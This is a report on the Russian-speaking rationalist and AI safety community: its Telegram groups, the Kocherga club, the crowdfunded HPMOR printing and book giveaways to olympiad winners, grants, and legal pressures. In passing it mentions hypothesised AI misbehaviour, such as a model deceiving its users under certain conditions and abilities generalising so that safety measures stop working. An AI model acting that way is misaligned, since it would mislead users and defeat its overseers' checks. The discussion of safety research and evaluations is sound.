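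The Russian-speaking effective altruism community has a Telegram channel, a chat and a Discord server. According to the EA Forum's *Russian-speaking EA community*, its members come from Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and other countries. The group also directs people to a Russian version of the 80,000 Hours career guide. Its EA Forum page listed no upcoming events in January 2026, though the chat may still have been active.

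Some meetings in Moscow take place outside venues like Monoid. An announcement headed *Moscow* invited readers of Scott Alexander's blog to a coffee shop on Baumanskaya Street on 6 October 2024.

### From reading groups to first projects

Two study groups were due to present their first projects at *AI Safety Fundamentals*, an online conference on 10 and 11 January 2025. One was a reading group on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to have beliefs and goals and to act on them. MIRI did much of the early work on it. The other group, Runway, was for people learning the skills to do safety research. Experts were also going to describe the state of the field and explain how to enter it.

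*The hard bits* advertised the conference, and attendees had to look for the link in Paperclip Minimizers. This suggests that the groups form a network, in which someone might hear of an event in a channel, attend it through a chat and then join a course. The announcement did not describe the projects, so it is hard to tell whether the groups had produced original research or beginners' exercises.

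In a comment on LessWrong, Meriton asked whether "embedded" in "embedded agency", a term from agent foundations, was closer to "built-in", as in an embedded controller, or to "ingrained". Researchers use the term for an agent that is part of the world it is reasoning about, unlike a chess player who looks at the board from outside. The English word covers both senses, but anyone translating the term or teaching it in Russian has to choose one.

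### Fundamental problems or better tests

The channel *The hard bits* takes its name from an essay by MIRI's Nate Soares, who argued that most plans for alignment avoid the parts of the problem that matter most. The channel's author explained to Russian readers that the term first meant one problem, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise much more widely and earlier safety measures stop working. People later used it for fundamental problems in general.

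The author argues that researchers should work on them because time is short. Situations that once sounded fantastic are becoming realistic, nobody has a solution, and progress on more ordinary problems has not transferred well to the fundamental ones. A researcher can publish steadily on tractable problems for years without finding anything that works on the systems that would be most dangerous.

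One argument for evaluations is that developers and governments have to decide now whether a model is safe enough to release, and they will decide badly if the tests are poor. Another is that experiments let researchers find out when they are wrong. They can soon test a claim that a particular model will deceive its users under certain conditions, whereas an argument about a future superintelligence is hard to check, even if it is correct.

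The two sides disagree mainly about how much people can learn about later models from today's. A series of good tests should give some warning if an AI's behaviour changes gradually as it becomes more capable, but if the behaviour changes abruptly, a model could pass every test and its successor could still be dangerous. The second argument appears in the 100-word sentence that Tapatakt had to break up for Russian readers.

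The disagreement is also about funding. According to an analysis shared by *The hard bits*, Open Philanthropy gave $28 million in grants for technical AI safety in 2024, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks and about $9 million to everything else. Excluding evaluations, the total had fallen by around 80% since 2022. The analyst, who had spent only a few hours on the figures, concluded that very few grants went directly towards making systems aligned or controllable.

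The channel's author nevertheless joined an evaluations hackathon with a team and invited readers to take part. The event ran from 25 January to 2 February 2025 and had 117 registrations when the author announced it. The organisers gave participants ten versions of one model, all with the same base but trained by different methods, so that they could compare how each method had affected the model's behaviour. The author said interest in evaluations was growing because they were near the top of the field's priorities, most of the funding went to them, and the British institute had recently paid generous prizes for good ones. The author added that MIRI itself had begun assessing evaluations to help direct effort to what mattered most.

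Meriton also seems comfortable with both. Besides running Monoid, Meriton appears to be the "Slava" who works part-time for Lens Academy, a free online course about misaligned superintelligence. Its founders complain that people finish broad introductions to AI safety without being able to explain why alignment is hard. Their course has students put the arguments into their own words, with an AI tutor questioning them, and meet weekly for a discussion. This is much closer to the concerns of *the hard bits* than to a notebook of Inspect exercises. In early 2026, a first group of 20 students was nearing the end of the seven-week course.

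In another comment, Meriton worried that an AI could be aligned with one person, in the sense that the person is happy with the goals it pursues, and that the person may still be unhappy with the consequences, especially when many other people have AIs pursuing goals of their own. The early stages of losing control could then feel like gaining power. Ordinary evaluations would probably miss this problem, because a test of any one of these AIs would show it doing what its owner wanted.

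Neither organiser presents the two approaches as rivals in these posts. The channel's argument is stronger as a complaint about where most of the money goes than as a reason not to teach evaluations. Monoid's course also devoted half its work to the assumptions behind the tests, which someone worried about the hard problems would want students to examine.

### Telegram, emigration and the law

Nearly all of these groups rely on Telegram, which the Russian state has been restricting since August 2025, when the communications regulator limited voice calls on it and on WhatsApp. The state has promoted its own messenger, Max, which would be a poor substitute for people who want a private discussion. In August 2026, Meduza's *Even the AI assistant inside Russia’s state-backed Max messenger* reported that the assistant was advising users to install Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp instead, warning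 that Max had no end-to-end encryption and might pass their data to government agencies in response to a lawful request.

There are no reports that the restrictions closed any of the AI safety groups or made them move to another service. Most were still rated "active" or better seven months after the limits on calls began, but a chat that had lost members inside Russia and kept those abroad could easily get the same rating.

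People in Russia who want to test AI models also have trouble getting access to them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do not work from Russian internet addresses, so people usually reach them through a VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from. *Punished for a Prompt*, an article in the independent Russian science publication T-invariant, says that the blocks are becoming harder to get round. People in Russia can still learn testing methods on models with downloadable weights, but this doesn't let them test the leading closed systems.

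Russia is also discussing a law on AI that could take effect on 1 September 2027. The draft would forbid users from trying to bypass a model's built-in security and control mechanisms in violation of its established operating rules. Safety researchers try to bypass such mechanisms to find weaknesses before someone else does, and people who play the game Gandalf do it for fun. The reference to operating rules may allow testing that a developer has authorised. T-invariant points out that the draft does not specify the penalty or explain how anyone would prove intent. So far, no group has reported changing its teaching because of the draft.

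Accepting foreign money has become riskier for Russian groups since Kocherga received its American grant in 2019. The authorities label people "foreign agents" and declare organisations "undesirable", and taking part in the work of an undesirable organisation is an offence. None of the groups described here is known to have received either label or to have turned down a grant because of these risks.

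People who leave Russia can stay in the chats and take Monoid's courses online. Some may also find a place to work in Serbia. On the *Long-Term Future Fund* page of Manifund, a website where projects seek charitable funding, Dusan Nesic advertised cheap office space in Belgrade for AI safety researchers and listed visa rules favourable to Russians as one advantage. The office was active in March 2026, but there is no public count of how many Russians have used it.

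## How large is the community, and has it influenced Russian-language discussion of AI risk?

In August 2018, the Russian rationalists' Slack chat had more than 1,500 registered members. In a typical week, about 150 of them were active and about 50 (about 3% of members) posted, according to Matyukhin's *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*. The community also had 13,000 followers on VK, Russia's largest social network, and lesswrong.ru had 800 unique visitors a day.

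The VK figure is the biggest and probably the least informative, since following a page takes one click and few people bother to unfollow. The figure for lesswrong.ru is also hard to interpret, because the month's readership could be anywhere from 800 people who came every day to 24,000 who came once each. Adding the three figures together would count keen members three times.

Judging by the Slack figures and attendance at Kocherga, perhaps 50–150 people were active in 2018, and several hundred more read or attended occasionally.

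The club doesn't seem to have shrunk in its first year online. In 2021 Matyukhin reported 8–12 events a week on Zoom, with 100–120 weekly registrations, about ten per event. Kocherga had held roughly as many events in its basement, and Habryka put its 2019 attendance at about 100 a week. But not everyone who registers for a Zoom call joins it, and one person could register for several.

Matyukhin gave these numbers to Nuño Sempere, who was checking what had become of the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) rated the $50,000 grant for Kocherga "as successful as expected". He relied largely on Matyukhin's account and, as a non-Russian, found the grant hard to judge. He also thought the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as it had been three years earlier.

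There is no similar count for 2026. The directory rates the Telegram groups without giving numbers, and the 3% from Slack can't be applied to a Telegram channel, where subscribers don't post. The few available figures are small. Monoid expected 100–150 people on its spring course. In late 2024, a specialist channel's post about its author's AI Safety Camp project drew 13 emoji reactions. The number of people seriously studying AI risk in Russian is probably in the low hundreds, but this is a guess based on thin evidence.

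### The audience for HPMOR

Yudkowsky's novel HPMOR drew far more interest in Russia than rationalist clubs did. The rationalist club Kocherga raised $7,000 from the public in 2017. By August 2018, the campaign to print HPMOR in Russian had raised ten times as much and was still going. Samin, who organised the campaign, calls it the best-funded crowdfunding campaign in Russian history.

He printed 21,000 copies, each a set of three hardbacks of about 630 pages. About 11,000 went to people who had backed the campaign. Kocherga, the main collection point in Moscow, handed out about 5,000 copies to 3,000 people. According to *Kocherga's leaflet*, most of these people knew the novel but not much about LessWrong or effective altruism.

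Samin has also said that he got 250,000 people to read HPMOR. If so, most of them must have read it online, because each printed copy would have needed about 12 readers even if he had given them all away. He had earlier thought a round of media coverage might bring in up to 30,000 online readers if everything went well. It is unclear how he arrived at the 250,000 figure, or how he could tell that these people would not have found the novel without him.

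The novel is about scientific reasoning, and someone can finish all three volumes without learning what alignment is. It can therefore affect the discussion of AI risk only if its readers go on to other material.

### Is a novel a good prize for a mathematician?

In early 2019, Mikhail Yagudin asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $28,000 to give HPMOR to about 650 young mathematicians, at roughly $43 each. The books would be given out at that year's European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), due to take place in St Petersburg in 2020. The organisers of both were willing to hand out the books as prizes.

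The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended the grant. Explaining the recommendation, Habryka wrote that a substantial number of the movement's most valued people, including some of the fund's managers, had come to it through HPMOR. Its characters form hypotheses, make predictions and drop the hypotheses that fail, and an attentive reader can use the same methods to work out the plot before the end. He thought olympiad participants were a good audience because they were very able and had not yet made choices such as where to go to university. Since many were minors, he wanted the gift to respect their autonomy, and he trusted the olympiads to ensure that it did.

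Habryka considered the team the weakest part of the case. He didn't know Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement of him. He was reassured because he believed Yagudin was coordinating with the people behind the Russian printing, but Samin has since said this was false.

One reader on the EA Forum objected that the fund had no evidence for the grant. The reader argued that to interest the winners in effective altruism, the fund could send them a cheaper book that was actually about the subject, or a link to a free talk by the philosopher Peter Singer. The reader added that the winners were among the people who least needed to be taught to reason, if that was the fund's aim.

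Supporters replied that olympiad organisers who had enjoyed HPMOR would hand it out, but would probably refuse to distribute a book about a movement. They also thought that even brilliant mathematicians could lack judgement about which questions matter, and that the novel helped them develop it. Some did not want to recruit schoolchildren, and would have been content for a reader to think hard about effective altruism and reject it.

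The critic was right that nobody had compared HPMOR with the alternatives. The supporters argued more convincingly about what the organisers would accept than about what effect the book would have. If the aim was to improve the winners' judgement rather than to recruit them, success would be harder to detect, and $28,000 is a lot to spend on an effect that nobody can observe.

The Centre for Effective Altruism had to approve the fund's grants, but a private donor paid for this one before the Centre had decided. The pandemic then prevented the St Petersburg olympiad from meeting in person, and it is unclear how many of the books reached anyone.

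### Samin's leftover books

Samin ran a separate project with the copies left over from his own printing. No effective altruist money had gone into it. In December 2022 he began sending copies to winners of Russian and international olympiads who asked for one, and after a few weeks he had sent 400.

In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, he wrote that he hoped the winners would read the novel, lend it to friends and absorb some of its values. Emails would then introduce them to the 80,000 Hours career guide and to material on particular causes, and he hoped some would join the movement and choose a cause. He had planned to translate and print the guide first and send it with the novel. But Russia had just banned favourable or even neutral mentions of LGBT people in books, and he wasn't sure HPMOR complied, so he decided to get rid of the copies quickly.

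By his own count, the books have gone to these groups:

| Where the copies are | Number | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Backers of the campaign | 11,000 | About the start of 2023 |
| Public libraries | 2,126 | January 2025 |
| Olympiad winners | About 1,500 | January 2025 |
| Computer science and machine learning students | Hundreds | August 2024 |
| Not yet given away | 5,500 | May 2026 |

The figures agree with one another and with his total of about 15,000 copies distributed by February 2025. By then the crowdfunded money had run out, and Samin and his colleagues had spent about 2.2 million roubles (more than $20,000) of their own money. Delivery cost about $5 a copy.

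In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, Samin (2025) wrote that he had contact details for all 1,500 winners, including more than 60 medallists from the IMO and its equivalent in computing, but that he and other Russian-speaking effective altruists were too busy to use the details. The only follow-up had been one message to those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, and "a couple of them became fellows".

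He was looking for someone to take over. He argued that most Russian-speaking researchers who understood the risk from AI would be more useful writing to the medallists and offering the promising ones a call than doing technical work, because this might bring very capable people into the field. That is his own estimate of what the list he compiled might produce, and after two years the list had led to about two fellows. He could still be right, since recruiting even one good researcher would justify writing many emails.

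Samin asks recipients for feedback some time after they get the books. In *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR* (2026), he reported that over half of respondents had rated the books ten out of ten. He has also said that the books' long-term effect is hard to measure. The high ratings are only mildly informative, because the respondents had asked for the novel, received it free and then chosen to fill in the form. The ratings show that these readers enjoyed the novel, but someone who enjoyed it could still go on to work on making AI more powerful.

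About 250 of the first 400 winners also requested *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on keeping AI under human control. Samin later bought 1,500 copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Russian, so a print edition exists, although MIRI's Russian press kit doesn't show one. He emailed 1,700 winners who had received HPMOR to offer them the book. Within a few days he had mailed 173 printed copies and sent 43 electronic ones.

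Up to 216 people, or about one in eight, were curious enough about the danger from AI to request a book on it. This is the best evidence that Russian readers of HPMOR will move on to alignment. But some students will request any free book, and a request doesn't show that they read the book or agreed with it.

### Popular writers and scientists

Pavel Komarovsky, a personal finance blogger who runs the channel RationalAnswer, has compiled an introductory reading list on AI safety. At least one specialist Telegram channel recommends it as a starting point for beginners, but this doesn't show how many people finished the reading or changed their minds.

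The rationalists have had good access to Russian popular science for years. Matyukhin wrote in 2018 that most of Moscow's well-known science popularisers had spoken at Kocherga. The club had also run games and talks at Geek Picnic, a science festival, and just hosted a conference on critical thinking. Famous science communicators, computer science professors, literary critics and a coach of Moscow's mathematics team have endorsed HPMOR. Samin said he could talk to people who ran news and science outlets with millions of followers and had read the book or heard good things about it. The state banned some of these outlets after the invasion of Ukraine, but they kept their followers on Telegram.

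All this is impressive for a community with perhaps 150 active members, but the endorsements were for a novel, HPMOR, and a popular scientist who praises it may think the argument about superintelligence is nonsense. The talks at Kocherga were mostly on subjects other than AI risk. In the winter of 2022–23, Samin planned to use his media contacts to tell olympiad winners about free copies of HPMOR.

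Universities can come to alignment without any help from the rationalists, for instance through computer security, the subject of HSE's elective.

### People who changed careers

Samin's strongest claim is that most Russian effective altruists came to the movement by reading HPMOR and then the Sequences, and that many of them now work full-time for the movement's organisations or as independent researchers. He called this evidence anecdotal and gave no names or numbers. Matyukhin wrote that people had changed careers and found jobs because of Kocherga, but did not say how many had gone into AI safety.

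Samin knows many of these people, so he may well be right about how they joined. But asking committed effective altruists what they once read would make almost any book popular among them look influential, because it leaves out everyone who read the book and did nothing about it. If his figure of 250,000 readers is roughly correct, that describes nearly all of HPMOR's readers. Some of the people he had in mind may also have read Yudkowsky in English, in which case the credit should go to Yudkowsky, and the Russian translators and printers made little difference.

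Samin's music-recognition startup allowed him to give more than $100,000 to effective altruist causes, including more than $60,000 to MIRI. He gave MIRI more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave Kocherga. His donations to MIRI helped pay for alignment research in California but did not directly support the discussion of AI risk in Russian.

### ChatGPT, critics and the Russian state

Interest in AI risk grew in many countries after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and leading researchers' warnings about extinction made the news the following spring. Russians could read about both without having heard of LessWrong. Growth in Russian AI safety groups since then is therefore poor evidence of what the older community achieved, unless the groups' members say that community brought them in.

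The crowdfunding campaign and the busy Slack of 2018 came before ChatGPT, which shows that the rationalists could find an audience on their own. But that audience had come mainly for HPMOR and for better reasoning. The community probably helped with the later interest in AI in a more modest way, by having translations, chats and a few people able to teach ready when newcomers arrived.

Some people dislike how the community recruits. Under the LessWrong version of *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, a commenter said the plan to approach the medallists "screams 'cult tactic'", and asked whether effective altruism existed to pick out valuable people for itself or to help everyone else. Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about what was probably the most important problem humanity had ever faced, and to be able to work on it if they chose to. His answer is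 reasonable up to a point, since people can ignore an email. The worry is more serious when recipients are still at school, and a parcel containing a free novel should probably tell them that the plan is meant to lead to a career in the movement.

Matyukhin was aware of the same suspicion and wrote that Kocherga didn't have a reputation as a "crazy cult", though he also admitted to wanting a "small cult-like following" for it. The regulars who wanted a broader programme complained instead that people who didn't understand mathematics felt left out.

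Russian critics of the community's influence on the AI debate are hard to find, perhaps because few outsiders have noticed enough influence to object to. Vardanian and the Russian-speaking critic of Soares disputed the argument about AI but did not criticize the people spreading it.

There is no sign of any effect on Russian AI policy either. The closest thing to a plan was Samin's hope to give hundreds of copies of HPMOR to students at the Yandex School of Data Analysis, a leading route into machine learning in Russia. He thought some of them might later hold positions where they could help prevent "an AI arms race started by Russia". He did send books to hundreds of students in the field, but it is unclear whether the Yandex school took part.

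The people best known for promoting these ideas are also badly placed to advise the Russian government. Matyukhin has left the country. Samin used to organise protests and helped Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation, and he thinks the authorities would probably imprison him if he went back. He now runs two small AI governance nonprofits, and in June 2026 he published a tracker of the super PACs, or political spending groups, trying to influence AI policy in the United States.
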